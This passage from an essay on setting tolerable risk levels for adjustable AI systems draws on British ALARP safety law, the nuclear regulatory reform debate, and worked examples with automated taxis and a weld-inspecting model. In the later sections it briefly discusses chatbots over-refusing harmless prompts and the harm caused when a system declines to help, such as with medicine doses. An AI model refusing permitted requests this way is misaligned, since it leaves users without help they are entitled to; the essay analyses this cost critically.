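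Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, distinguish capability thresholds, which define what a model must be able to do before it needs extra safeguards, from risk thresholds, which limit how likely and how severe a harm may be. They call risk thresholds more principled because a capability is only a stand-in for risk, which also depends on how many people want to misuse the model and how well society can defend itself. A risk threshold can apply the same standard to cyberattacks and biological weapons. A company that sets one in advance will also find it harder to decide after a bad result that the risk was acceptable.

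Another weakness of capability thresholds for adjustable systems is that they can show that a model needs safeguards, but not how strict those safeguards should be. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, for example, are the same model with different safeguards, so they cross any capability threshold together even though their risks differ.

Suppose a regulator sets a risk threshold that allows a model to add no more than a one-in-10,000 chance each year of a successful biological attack. Analysts think that ten groups a year would try to use the model for such an attack, and that without safeguards it would raise each group's chance of success by one in 1,000. Without safeguards, the added risk would be about one in 100 a year, so the safeguards have to block about 99% of it. If there are really 100 such groups, the safeguards have to block about 99.9%.

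Koessler and colleagues call regulators "the most legitimate actors" to define the acceptable risk, even though they consider risk estimates for AI very unreliable. One reason they give is that the developer has the best evidence about how much its model would help, while intelligence agencies know most about how many groups might try. There are also few past incidents to learn from, and a company that must stay under a limit has a motive to produce a low estimate, so a regulator might have to make its own. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and relying mainly on the capability thresholds for now.

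Since 2024, legislators have made some progress towards this. The Code defines its tiers by capability thresholds and lets companies add risk estimates. SB-53 made thresholds, previously a voluntary promise, a legal duty for large developers. But President Trump revoked the US executive order that had required companies to report on their most powerful models. Companies must now document more, but neither the Code nor SB-53 states how much risk is too much, and Stelling and colleagues' low scores for risk tolerance suggest that companies have not done so either.

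Regulators might not agree on a figure either. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of limits for accidents that kill 1,000 people. The yearly chance regarded as acceptable ranged from one in 100 billion, for fixed installations and tunnels in Switzerland, to one in a million, for transporting dangerous substances in Britain. Some variation makes sense because activities differ in their benefits, but a 100,000-fold range is hard to explain that way. Political accountability gives regulators the right to choose a limit, but it doesn't give them a reliable method for choosing one.

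### The British standard for self-driving cars

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 gives the decision to the transport secretary, who must authorise a vehicle before it can legally drive itself on the roads. The minister has to be satisfied that the vehicle can drive itself to an acceptably safe standard and with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. The minister judges this using a published statement of safety principles. Under the Act, these principles must be designed to make the vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and to make roads safer overall.

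The phrase comes from traffic law, which treats driving as careless when it falls below what people would expect of a competent and careful driver. This standard is higher than the average driver's, because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones.

This standard sets a ceiling on risk in words. A manufacturer could still offer a gentle and a brisk driving style, as long as both met the standard. It would struggle to get approval for anything like Tesla's assertive profile of 2021, because a car that regularly rolls through stop signs does not have a low risk of breaking traffic law. Users would keep some choice, but neither they nor the manufacturer could waive the limit that protects people outside the car, such as cyclists.

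Measuring whether a car meets the standard is much harder. About five people die for every billion miles driven on British roads. A self-driving fleet would need to cover about 600 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate was below even this average. Careful drivers presumably do better than the average, but there are no separate official figures for them. The minister will therefore have to rely on simulations, minor crashes and near misses as well, and the safety principles will need to specify the weight given to each kind of evidence.

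The government asked for evidence on the principles in summer 2025 and planned to have the whole Act working in the second half of 2027. On that timetable, the standard would be fully in use more than three years after Parliament chose it.

### What a regulator needs to know

Critics of regulation can point to that delay and to the 16-month postponement of the AI Act's rules for stand-alone systems. They can add that regulators know less than the companies they supervise, listen too much to industry, and prefer caution because the public blames them for allowing a death but rarely for delaying a benefit. These are good reasons not to let a regulator choose the exact setting, but they apply less to a ceiling, which takes less knowledge to set.

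To choose the best cut-off for each hospital, a regulator would need the same local knowledge as the hospital and would have to keep it up to date. To set a ceiling, it needs to decide how much harm is too much and check that nobody exceeds that limit. For the police, checking a 2% ceiling on false matches would take at least 149 test searches for each group of people, even if the software made no errors. A police force or an independent laboratory could run these tests.

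Very rare harms are harder to measure. Showing that a failure happens less than once in a million uses would take about three million uses without a failure, and nobody can run such a trial for catastrophes. For these risks, a regulator would have to rely on estimates and capability thresholds, as Koessler and colleagues recommend. The claim that setting a ceiling takes little knowledge is therefore much weaker for the most serious harms.

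A ceiling on harm also partly makes up for regulators' slowness, because it doesn't need rewriting whenever a company releases a new model. Koessler and colleagues argue that it encourages companies to find cheaper ways to comply. But it won't cover kinds of harm the regulator hasn't thought of.

Regulatory capture is a serious worry. Fraser and Bello y Villarino note that standards bodies are typically made up of technology industry insiders, with little room for anyone else. Governments can also have a stake in the outcome, as the Home Office does in the matching software it bought for the police. A published ceiling offers some protection because journalists and courts can easily see a change from 2% to 5%, but can't easily see a private understanding about what is "acceptable". The body that sets the ceiling should also be independent of any department that runs the system.

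Overcaution is the hardest of these problems to solve with a ceiling. If a regulator sets the ceiling too high, developers, deployers and users can still choose a stricter setting, but if it sets the ceiling too low, none of them can correct the mistake. The ceiling should therefore mark the level of risk that nobody may impose on others, not the setting the regulator thinks ideal. A company could then operate right at the ceiling even when a cheap change would make its system much safer. A regulator can prevent that by also setting a test for risks below the ceiling, as British safety law does by combining tolerability limits with a requirement to reduce risks as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

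## How British safety law decides when a risk is low enough

British law leaves most safety decisions to the organisation that creates the risk, but the organisation must prove that it reduced the risk far enough. The main statute, the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, requires employers to protect their staff, and anyone else their work endangers, "so far as is reasonably practicable". Engineers and regulators call this duty ALARP, and whoever bears it the duty holder. The Act covers injury and ill health, so its tests can only serve as a model for other harms from AI, such as a lost pension or a wrongful arrest.

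### Weighing risk against sacrifice

The test comes from a lawsuit over a death in a coal mine. Part of the side of an underground roadway fell on a miner named Edwards and killed him. The National Coal Board, which ran the mine, had put no supports there. His widow sued, and the Board argued that supporting the roadway was not reasonably practicable.

In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal explained what that phrase means. Before any accident happens, the owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble". The owner can leave the risk alone only if it shows "a gross disproportion between them", with the risk insignificant next to the sacrifice. The Board lost because it had not shown this.

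The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, quotes the passage in *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide for its inspectors. HSE concludes that an employer should presume a safety measure is required and drop it only if the cost is grossly out of proportion. In its deliberately easy examples, spending £1 million to save five employees from bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, but spending the same sum to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is not.

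Most decisions don't reach this comparison, because inspectors first ask whether the employer follows relevant good practice. HSE treats good practice as the minimum, and an employer that uses another method must show that it controls the risk at least as well. A practice counts only once HSE has judged that it satisfies the law, so a few unusually careful companies can't raise the legal standard for everyone. This requirement also partly addresses Fraser and Bello y Villarino's worry that, under European law, the habits of the largest companies could become the standard by default.

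New technology often has no recognised good practice. The employer then has to compare the risk directly with the sacrifice needed to reduce it. Anyone choosing a risk setting for most AI systems today is in the same position.

### Limits above and below

*Edwards* gave employers a way to compare costs and risks, but it didn't set a level above which a risk is unacceptable regardless of cost, or one below which a risk is too small to need action. The public inquiry into Sizewell B, a nuclear power station planned for the Suffolk coast, raised this problem, and its 1987 report called on HSE to publish the levels of risk it considered tolerable. HSE did so in 1988, and its 2001 document *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* set out the same approach for industry in general.

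The framework has three bands, based on a person's chance of dying from the activity in a year:

| Band | Workers | Members of the public | What normally follows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 | The activity stops unless the duty holder can bring the risk down |
| Tolerable if ALARP | Between the limits | Between the limits | The duty holder adopts every measure whose cost is not grossly disproportionate |
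| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Below 1 in a million | Regulators seek no further reduction, but the legal duty remains |

HSE judged an annual risk of death of 1 in 1,000 to be about the most that any large group of workers should face for much of their working lives. The limit for the public is ten times stricter because the risk is imposed on them for the benefit of society as a whole. An annual risk of one in a million is very small compared with the annual risk of dying from any cause, which averages about 1 in 100 over a lifetime.

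These figures are guidelines, and most are not legal limits. They apply to a hypothetical person at greatest risk, such as someone who lives beside the factory fence, so an employer can't hide a serious danger to a few people in a low average. But a limit for one person doesn't account for how many people are exposed, so HSE also considers societal risk, the chance of an accident that harms many people at once. In 2001 it proposed treating an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if the chance of it happening is above 1 in 5,000 a year.

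### How much cost is too much

To apply the test with numbers, analysts divide the cost of a measure by the number of deaths they expect it to prevent. They then divide the result by the value of preventing a fatality, the sum officials assign to preventing one death. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, written for inspectors of major hazards such as chemical plants, puts this value at about £1 million, a figure from around 2001. It means that an average person would pay about £10 to reduce their own chance of death by 1 in 100,000, not that £1 million is the price of a particular person's life.

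Suppose a new valve costs £400,000 and would prevent an expected 0.1 deaths over the life of a plant. That is £4 million for each death prevented, or four times the official value. Whether this cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit depends on how dangerous the plant already is, because the law requires more spending relative to the benefit when the risk is higher.

HSE has rules of thumb for this disproportion factor, the maximum ratio of cost to benefit. Its nuclear inspectors started from figures that HSE gave to the Sizewell B inquiry, which were up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. For major hazards, HSE uses a factor of at least 1, and possibly at least 2, when the risk is close to broadly acceptable, and at least 10 at the boundary with the unacceptable band. The valve would therefore probably be optional at a very safe plant and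 compulsory at one close to the limit.

Between those two points, inspectors use their judgement. HSE's guidance on cost-benefit analysis says that HSE has no algorithm for deciding when a disproportion is gross, and that the courts have given no authoritative guidance on which factors to consider. At a plant in the middle of the range, two competent inspectors could disagree about whether a factor of four is gross. This is a weakness in a test meant to establish when people may stop reducing a risk.

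The estimates can matter even more than the factor. HSE warns its major-hazards inspectors that the estimated frequency of an accident may be ten or more times too high or too low. If accidents at the plant are ten times as likely as the analysts thought, the valve prevents one death and costs less than half the official value. If they are a tenth as likely, it costs 40 times that value per death prevented. HSE leans towards safety when the uncertainty is large or the worst case is very bad, and says the duty holder should then adopt any measure that looks reasonable on its face.

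Other parts of the calculation also favour safety measures. The duty holder must subtract any money a measure saves it from the measure's cost, so a valve that also reduces repair bills counts as costing less than its price. HSE also discounts future safety benefits at 1.5% a year, but future costs at 3.5%. A benefit worth £1 million in 20 years' time therefore counts as about £742,000 today, compared with £503,000 at the higher rate.

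A duty holder that uses such an analysis to reject a measure should also vary the assumptions and show whether the result changes. HSE doesn't accept the analysis as the whole argument, or as a reason to fall below established good practice. These limits are sensible when the duty holder doing the analysis would also have to pay for the measure.

### Choosing between safeguards

HSE requires a duty holder with several ways to reduce a risk to adopt every option, or combination of options, that is reasonably practicable, not simply the one that is the best value for money. It says the law also rules out accepting a less protective option because it is much cheaper.

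A choice between two fire-protection systems shows how far this departs from ordinary cost-benefit analysis. The building has room for only one. System A costs £5 million and prevents four deaths, and system B costs £1 million and prevents three. If preventing each death is valued at £1 million, A makes a net loss of £1 million and B gives a net benefit of £2 million, so B is the better choice under ordinary analysis.

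Under ALARP, option A costs £1.25 million for each death prevented. Its disproportion factor of 1.25 is too small to be gross at any level of risk, so the duty holder has to install A. The duty holder might object that moving from B to A costs £4 million to save one more life. But HSE wants each option measured against the same starting point, which keeps a cheap option from making a safer one look too expensive. The drawback is that the extra £4 million might have saved more lives elsewhere.

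The duty holder must also count any risk that a measure moves to someone else. HSE gives the example of a site that stops storing a hazardous substance in bulk and keeps it in drums instead. The neighbours are safer because less of the substance can escape at once, but the workers who change the drums face a new danger, which the site must weigh against the benefit.

This rule covers only risks within the duty holder's control, which leaves a gap where organisations depend on each other. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025) gives the example of a dockyard that delays safety improvements and so affects the safety of operations at sea. Each organisation can satisfy the law for its own hazards while nobody has a duty to keep the total risk down. AI systems have a similar division of labour, with one company building the model and another using it.

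### Taking a safeguard away

So far the question has been whether to add protection. Safety engineers use the term "reverse ALARP" for attempts to justify removing existing protection by reversing the argument.

Suppose a refinery's own fire crew costs £3 million a year and prevents one death every five years on average. Each death prevented costs £15 million, a factor of 15. The operator argues that the law would probably not make it hire a crew if it had none, so the law should let it dismiss the crew it has.

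HSE doesn't accept a saving alone as a reason to relax control measures. It tells its major-hazards inspectors that such relaxation "will be exceptional". Its two examples of a good reason are new evidence that a substance is far less toxic than people thought and a large fall in the number of people at risk. More generally, inspectors can accept weaker controls when sound evidence shows that the risk is smaller, provided the new arrangements are still ALARP.

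The calculation is the same whether a site is adding a fire crew or removing one, so the refinery has a fair complaint. A rival with no crew could keep operating that way, and the two sites would be held to different standards only because of their histories. HSE itself accepts that an old plant may not have to meet every standard for a new one, because of the cost of rebuilding it.

The rule is still defensible because the refinery is arguing for a change that would gain it £3 million a year, using its own estimate of how little the crew matters, while other people would bear the extra risk. The refinery has also shown that it can operate with the crew. A presumption against removal makes the operator produce evidence that something has changed. This matters even more for an AI system, because someone can relax its safety limits in seconds at no cost.

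HSE allows a company to relax its safeguards in one case even though the danger has not changed. A company that voluntarily adopted a stricter standard than the law required can go back to one that HSE accepts as ALARP, such as an approved code of practice. Without this exception, companies would have a reason never to exceed the minimum. But the exception also gives a company a motive to describe every safeguard it wants to drop as a voluntary extra, and it is hard to apply where there is no accepted standard to go back to.

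### The dispute over the word "gross"

The Act itself requires only what is "reasonably practicable". Judges added the word "gross", and Lord Mance objected to it in the Supreme Court case *Baker v Quantum Clothing* (2011). The case concerned a knitting-factory worker whose hearing had suffered from noise at work, and the court found for the employers by three votes to two. Lord Mance, in the majority, called the gross disproportion test "an unjustified gloss" on the statute, which he thought required only that the employer do all that was reasonably practicable.

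HSE has kept the gross disproportion test in the guidance described above, which it last updated in 2023 and 2024. According to Fingleton, lawyers disagree about whether Lord Mance's remark binds other courts. Fingleton also points to earlier cases in which courts asked only whether the cost was disproportionate.

The word "gross" matters when a measure costs more than its benefit but not vastly more. A plant close to the limit of tolerable risk would have to install a valve that costs four times its benefit if the law excused only gross disproportion, but not if it excused any measure that costs more than its benefit.

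Fingleton, an economist, led the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, which the government appointed to find out why Britain builds nuclear plants so slowly and expensively. In November 2025 the taskforce proposed dropping the word "gross" and asking whether a measure is proportionate. Decision-makers would consider the nature of the hazard, its likelihood, the severity of the harm and the number of people exposed, along with the cost, time and difficulty of the measure and any official guidance. They would also consider whether the measure might prevent a desirable activity.

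The proposal has good arguments behind it. Fingleton says that other countries don't use the concept of gross disproportion, and that the law needs to be clear if companies are to make more use of cost-benefit analysis, as the Taskforce wants. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which supervises nuclear sites, has acknowledged that some interpretations of the duty have led to disproportionate results, which it attributes to both industry and regulators.

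But the Taskforce's own evidence mostly shows people misapplying the present test. In one case, inspectors questioned the position of the spent-fuel pool in a Japanese reactor design because Sizewell B had a limit on how high operators could lift fuel. One suggested alternative needed a 230-metre ramp. ONR accepted the original design after a long and costly argument. Fingleton calls the alternatives "grossly disproportionate" and says some would have increased the risk, so the existing law already excluded them. The case is a good reason to improve training and guidance, but it is weak evidence that the word "gross" caused the problem.

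The complaint about radiation targets is stronger. ONR's benchmark for a nuclear site's yearly dose to a member of the public is 0.02 millisieverts. It comes from dividing the one-in-a-million risk by 5% per sievert, a standard estimate of how much radiation raises the risk of death. The average person in Britain receives 2.6 millisieverts a year from all sources, 130 times as much. By the same estimate, that dose carries a risk of about 1 in 7,700 a year, which would exceed HSE's limit for the public if an employer imposed it.

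People may reasonably tolerate more risk from nature and medicine than from a power company, so the comparison doesn't prove the target wrong. The estimate is also very uncertain at such low doses. But companies often treat the benchmark as a target they must reach, although it was meant to help inspectors decide when to stop pressing for further safety improvements. A guideline for when a risk is too small to pursue can become a demand to eliminate risk, and the same could happen to a published ceiling or floor for AI.

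### Who should define a tolerable risk

The Taskforce also wanted ministers to define tolerable risk for the nuclear industry, because the definition depends on how society values nuclear power's benefits and dangers. Regulators would then presume that risks at or below the broadly acceptable level were ALARP unless there were strong reasons to think otherwise. At present, a duty holder must adopt a cheap improvement even when the risk is that low.

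In March 2026 the UK government accepted all 47 of the Taskforce's recommendations in principle, but it was more cautious about the proposed presumption. Its *Building our nuclear nation* (2026) referred it to an independent expert panel, which was to report by June. The panel would examine how the nuclear industry applies the three bands. It would not revise HSE's framework or numbers, so the limits for other industries would not change.

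The government also promised to put a definition into law, but its paper leaves unclear whether the "grossly disproportionate" test will survive. The main text commits ministers to defining the phrase, which suggests that it will. The annex instead refers to clarifying "proportionality" in light of the Taskforce's proposal, which would abolish the test. The paper also states the present test in reverse, as whether the benefit is grossly disproportionate to the cost. Taken literally, this would excuse employers from the measures that do the most good for the least money.

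Removing "gross" would make some measures that are now compulsory optional, which is hard to reconcile with ministers' claim that the change will not reduce protection for workers or the public. The best reply is that safety spending has diminishing returns and that delay also harms people if it keeps more harmful sources of energy running. This is a serious argument for looking at the whole energy system, but acting on it would mean less protection for people who live near a reactor, for the sake of benefits that mostly go to others.

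Critics also object to how the government frames the problem. In March, the barristers' chambers 39 Essex argued that describing caution as inefficiency shifts the baseline for judging proportionality (39 Essex Chambers' *A “Radical Reset” or Regulatory Recalibration?* (2026)). On this view, the law is cautious by design because nuclear accidents can be catastrophic. The chambers added that stronger direction from ministers could threaten regulators' independence from government, which protects safety decisions from political and economic pressure.

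Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone of the University of Sussex go further in an article reprinted as nuclear-news' *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (2026). They say the reforms rest on assumption instead of evidence, play down safety risks and deny any trade-offs. They suspect that one motive is to sustain the industry that builds Britain's nuclear submarines. Sophie Bolt, who leads the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, points to the accidents at Windscale, Chernobyl and Fukushima and says that cutting the rules will make the industry more dangerous (Salisbury CND, *Sophie Bolt (CND)*, 2026). Her organisation opposes nuclear power altogether, and those accidents don't show whether a particular filter or ramp is worth its cost.

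The worry about independence matters most of these to who should decide. Elected ministers have a better claim than engineers to say how much risk the country should bear. But this government is funding new reactors and wants them built quickly, so it has a stake in the answer. Ministers could reduce the conflict by publishing a numerical limit and leaving an independent regulator to apply it to each plant.

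### Where the reform stands

The work is behind schedule. In September, the Centre for British Progress, a think tank, found that only 10 of the 47 recommendations had progressed significantly and that the clarification of risk definitions was more than 90 days late (Wangmo, 2026, *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*). A separate panel overseeing all the reforms first met in July, according to ONR's *Experts attend inaugural nuclear regulatory reform oversight panel* (2026).

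ONR has moved faster on its own guidance. It consulted over the summer on the principles its inspectors use to assess safety, and planned to publish the final version in December 2026 (Nuclear Industry Association's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new safety rules* (2026)). On 30 September it published a policy stressing that relevant good practice is a concept that regulators use and the law does not prescribe.

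The King's Speech in May announced a Nuclear Regulation Bill but gave very little detail. In late July, 39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulation Bill* (2026) pointed out that a new meaning for proportionality in the 1974 Act could affect every high-hazard industry under the Act, even though the government is targeting nuclear power. *UK Races to Rewrite Nuclear Rules by 2027* (Bradstock, 2026) reported that in November the government was still working to complete all its reforms by the end of 2027. Until a new definition takes effect, an employer that does not want to reduce a risk further must still show gross disproportion, as the Coal Board failed to do in 1949.

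## Which setting the test picks, with a worked example

This invented example uses the British test to choose between an AI system's settings. Suppose a company runs automated taxis in a city, and 100,000 people ride in them or share the streets with them. The software has five risk settings, from 5 (boldest) to 1 (most cautious). At the cautious end, the taxis drive more slowly, leave wider gaps and turn down more trips in bad weather, which saves lives but costs money. Officials put the value of preventing a fatality at £2 million.

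| Setting | Deaths a year | Cost a year | Average yearly risk of death |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 (boldest) | 2.0 | £0 | 1 in 50,000 |
| 4 | 1.2 | £1.2m | 1 in 83,000 |
| 3 | 0.7 | £3.7m | 1 in 143,000 |
| 2 | 0.4 | £7.3m | 1 in 250,000 |
| 1 (most cautious) | 0.2 | £13.3m | 1 in 500,000 |

These figures treat each crash as a separate event, although taxis that run the same software can share a fault.

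For the public, the tolerability limits are yearly risks of death of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million. Among 100,000 people, that means 10 and 0.1 deaths a year. All five settings fall between these limits, so the company has to compare costs with benefits to choose one.

That result depends on who counts as exposed. HSE applies its limits to the person at greatest risk, not to the average. A cyclist who passes the main pick-up point every day might face ten times the average risk. The cyclist's risk would then be 1 in 5,000 at setting 5 and about 1 in 8,300 at setting 4. Both exceed the limit, so the company would have to rule out both settings. But if it counted all 2.5 million people in the region as exposed, the average risk at setting 5 would be 1 in 1.25 million, which looks broadly acceptable even though two people would still die each year.

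### One step at a time

One way to apply the test is to start at the boldest setting and work out what each step towards caution costs and achieves.

| Step | Deaths prevented | Benefit | Extra cost | Cost divided by benefit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 to 4 | 0.8 | £1.6m | £1.2m | 0.75 |
| 4 to 3 | 0.5 | £1.0m | £2.5m | 2.5 |
| 3 to 2 | 0.3 | £0.6m | £3.6m | 6 |
| 2 to 1 | 0.2 | £0.4m | £6.0m | 15 |

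Ordinary cost-benefit analysis would stop at setting 4, because every later step costs more than it is worth. Under ALARP, the company has to continue until the next step's cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit, so the stopping point depends on the disproportion factor. With a factor of 1 or 2, the company still stops at setting 4. A factor of 3 takes it to setting 3, and a factor of 10 takes it to setting 2. It would need a factor of 15 to reach setting 1.

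HSE's rules of thumb cover low and high risks to the public, but the risk from the boldest taxi setting falls between them. In *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for inspectors of major chemical sites, HSE assumed that the factor rises with the risk from 1 to a suggested maximum of 10, but called the way it rises "still unclear". If it rises in a straight line between the two tolerability limits, the factor for setting 5 is about 2.7, and the company ends up at setting 3. If it rises by an equal amount each time the risk grows tenfold, the factor is about 6.9, and the company ends up at setting 2.

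Raising the value of preventing a fatality has the same effect as raising the factor, because their product is the most the company must spend to prevent one death. With a factor of 2, raising the value from £2 million to £2.5 million moves the company from setting 4 to setting 3. Officials have also used different values for different kinds of death. A draft HSE checklist from 2004, held by UKOPA (2025), an association of pipeline operators, valued preventing a death at £1.25 million, and at twice that if the death was from cancer.

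The way savings are counted can also change the result. Suppose the step from 4 to 3 also saves the company £400,000 a year in repairs, which the table leaves out. HSE wants duty holders to subtract such savings from the cost, which gives £2.1 million divided by £1 million, or 2.1. But the draft checklist noted that some duty holders count savings as benefits, which gives £2.5 million divided by £1.4 million, or about 1.8. With a factor of 2, the company stays at setting 4 under the first method and moves to setting 3 under the second.

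### Where the comparison starts

The company could instead compare every setting with the boldest one, setting 5. Setting 3, for example, costs £3.7 million more than setting 5 and prevents 1.3 deaths, worth £2.6 million, so its ratio is 1.42. The ratios for settings 4, 3, 2 and 1 are 0.75, 1.42, 2.28 and 3.69. They rise more slowly than before because each one averages in the cheap first step from setting 5 to setting 4.

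| Disproportion factor | Setting reached step by step | Setting reached when comparing with the boldest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 10 | 2 | 1 |

HSE requires a duty holder to compare all options with the same baseline, which supports the right-hand column. A taxi can use only one setting at a time, so the settings are alternatives, like the two fire-protection systems described earlier.

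But HSE's guidance for chemical sites also told operators to ask what more they could do to reduce the risk, and why they hadn't done it. A company already at setting 2 would answer that it could move to setting 1, but at a cost of £30 million for each death prevented. This step-by-step reasoning is the better guide if the company could save more lives by spending the £6 million on something else, such as safer pick-up points.

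HSE has since withdrawn both the note containing the baseline rule and the guidance for chemical sites. It is also reviewing its general ALARP guidelines for inspectors, though it does not intend to change the principles of the tolerability framework (HSE, 2025). People choosing an AI setting therefore cannot treat the baseline as settled.

A common baseline also gives the developer a lot of influence, because the developer decides which settings exist. Suppose it adds a reckless setting 6, which kills six people a year and costs £800,000 less than setting 5. Measured from setting 6, setting 1 has a ratio of only 1.2, so a company with a factor of 2 must now adopt setting 1, when before it only had to adopt setting 3. The developer can also weaken the requirement by removing settings, even when the removal should make the public safer. If it removes settings 5 and 4, the baseline becomes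 setting 3, from which setting 2 has a ratio of 6. A company with a factor of 3 can then stay at setting 3, although with the full menu it would have had to adopt setting 2.

A developer can similarly manipulate step-by-step comparison by choosing the size of the steps. If the developer offers only settings 5, 3 and 1, the step from 3 to 1 has a ratio of 9.6, so a company using a factor of 10 ends up at setting 1. If setting 2 had been available, the company could have stopped there.

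Whoever chooses the factor and the baseline therefore largely chooses the setting. A company that chose both itself could follow the test carefully and still justify any setting from 4 to 1, so its calculation would show little more than its own preference.

### What counts as a sacrifice

The example combines all the losses from caution into one figure, regardless of who bears them. *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP* (ONR, 2025) allows nuclear companies to count their direct costs and lost profits, but not losses outside their own business. On that approach, a taxi company could count the fares it loses by turning down trips, but probably not the time its passengers lose on slower ones.

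Suppose half of each cost in the example is the value of passengers' lost time. If that half doesn't count, the step-by-step ratios fall to 0.375, 1.25, 3 and 7.5. The test then picks setting 3 instead of 4 with a factor of 2, and setting 1 instead of 2 with a factor of 10.

The effect would be much larger for a chatbot. In the moderation test described earlier, going from the cautious cut-off to the very cautious one stopped 17 more harmful prompts but refused 190 more harmless ones. If users pay a flat monthly fee, those refusals may cost the developer almost nothing. Counting only the developer's sacrifice would then require the very cautious cut-off, whatever the factor. That isn't a sensible way to choose the setting, because it ignores most of the system's usefulness.

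If users' losses count, a company that wants a bold setting has a reason to exaggerate them. ONR's treatment of power-station outages suggests a limit on what to count. If a safety measure only extends an outage that would have happened anyway, the operator can count only the extension. Similarly, a user who finds the same answer elsewhere in two minutes has lost two minutes, not the full value of the answer.

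The company must also avoid counting the same loss twice. If a passenger would have paid up to £12 for a £10 trip, refusing the trip costs the passenger £2 and the company its profit on the fare. Adding £12 and £10 would overstate their combined loss. A careful duty holder would list users' losses separately and show which setting the test picks with and without them.

### When caution causes harm

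Refusing to help can also hurt people. If the taxi turns away a passenger on an icy night, they may drive home drunk. If a chatbot won't discuss medicine doses, a parent may have to guess the right one.

HSE's rule on transferred risk requires the duty holder to subtract such harm from the benefit of the measure. Suppose the move from setting 3 to setting 2 prevents 0.3 deaths in taxi crashes but causes 0.15 deaths among people the taxis turn away. The net benefit is 0.15 deaths prevented, or £300,000, and the ratio doubles from 6 to 12. A company with a factor of 10 would now stop at setting 3. If the move from 2 to 1 prevented 0.2 deaths and caused 0.25, more people would die at setting 1 than at setting 2, and no factor could justify the move.

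However, the duty holder counts transferred risk only to the extent that it controls that risk. The taxi company doesn't control whether someone drives drunk, so it might have to leave out those 0.15 deaths and adopt a setting that saves half as many lives as its calculation suggests. But it does control what happens when it refuses a ride, and could offer to call a human driver. Similarly, a chatbot could give the number of a medical helpline. A company that claims caution is dangerous should have to show that it tried such remedies first.

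ONR can consider how a decision changes risks beyond the duty holder's own undertaking, for instance at another company's site. But it believes it has no lawful authority to weigh national questions such as "keeping the lights on". The UK government plans to let it consider national security, climate and economic growth. A regulator for AI would need clear powers of this kind to approve a bolder setting on the grounds that refusals were hurting people elsewhere.

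### What each party would have to show

The developer would have to measure the harm at every setting it offers, including the boldest. It would also have to consider settings it could build but hasn't, because it can't justify a bold setting just by showing that the next more cautious one it offers is too expensive. Suppose it could add a setting between 2 and 1 that turns down trips only in snow, and that this would prevent 0.1 deaths a year for £1 million. The ratio is 5, so a company with a factor of 10 should adopt it, even though it could reject setting 1.

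A deployer would have to show that a more cautious setting would be grossly disproportionate for its own roads and customers. It couldn't argue that it was too small to pay, because ONR holds duty holders of every size to the same standard and excludes what they can afford from the comparison. The deployer would also have to show this again when the software, the traffic or the available safeguards changed.

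The 1974 Act places this duty on employers, so a private passenger who wants a faster ride doesn't have to prove anything. A company that lets passengers choose would have to show that the boldest setting it offers already reduces the risk to pedestrians as far as is reasonably practicable. A nervous passenger could then ask for a gentler ride, but no passenger could choose a bolder setting. This gives passengers less choice than most defenders of user control want.

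A regulator isn't the duty holder, but it should publish the factor, the baseline and the value of preventing a fatality, with its reasons, before companies do their calculations. For major hazards, HSE told inspectors to judge gross disproportion as a team. This reduces the influence of any one inspector, but a company still doesn't know in advance what the team will accept. The courts ultimately decide whether a duty holder has done enough.

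### The test applied to a model that inspects welds

Engineers have already tried to apply ALARP to machine learning. Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?*, define model risk as the average consequence of using a model:

R = sum of P(s) × P(o given s) × I(s, o)

Here s is a situation the model may face, o is an output it may give, and I is the resulting loss, with benefits counted as negative losses. The sum covers every combination of situation and output. A company calculates R for each model it could use and for its existing method, then chooses the option with the lowest R. The same formula would work for a risk setting if the company treated each setting as a separate model.

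The worked example is a neural network that sorts X-ray images of welds into sound welds and three kinds of defect: cracks, gas bubbles (porosity) and joints that the metal hasn't fully filled (lack of penetration). On 246 test images, it passed 2 of 64 cracked welds and 7 of 45 porous ones as sound. It caught all 60 welds with lack of penetration and wrongly flagged 5 of 77 sound welds as defective.

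Di Francesco and colleagues compared three ways of working. An inspector could check every image for £350, the model could decide alone, or the model could send an image to an inspector whenever it detected a crack or lack of penetration. The average costs per image, including repairs and later failures, were:

| True state of the weld | Inspector | Model alone | Model with referral |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
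| Sound | £350 | £93 | £44 |
| Cracked | £1,350 | £3,156 | £3,441 |
| Porous | £850 | £2,424 | £2,283 |
| Lack of penetration | £3,350 | £4,502 | £4,825 |

Using the model saves money on sound welds and loses money on defective ones, so the best method depends on how many welds are sound. If the three defects are equally common, referral does better than the inspector once about 84.5% of welds are sound. A shipyard with careful welders should therefore use the same model differently from one with poor welders. This supports the deployer's claim to know its own circumstances.

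The method also counts the expected cost of errors that testing couldn't rule out. Although the model caught all 60 welds with lack of penetration, the statistical assumptions leave a chance of about 1 in 64 that it would pass the next one as sound. That error would cost £97,500 on average, which adds about £1,500 to the expected cost of each weld with this defect. Di Francesco and colleagues also calculate how much it would be worth to reduce this uncertainty through more testing. For 100 images with lack of penetration, even perfect information about the model's reliability would be worth no more than £5,107. They treat the risk as ALARP once further testing would cost more than it is worth.

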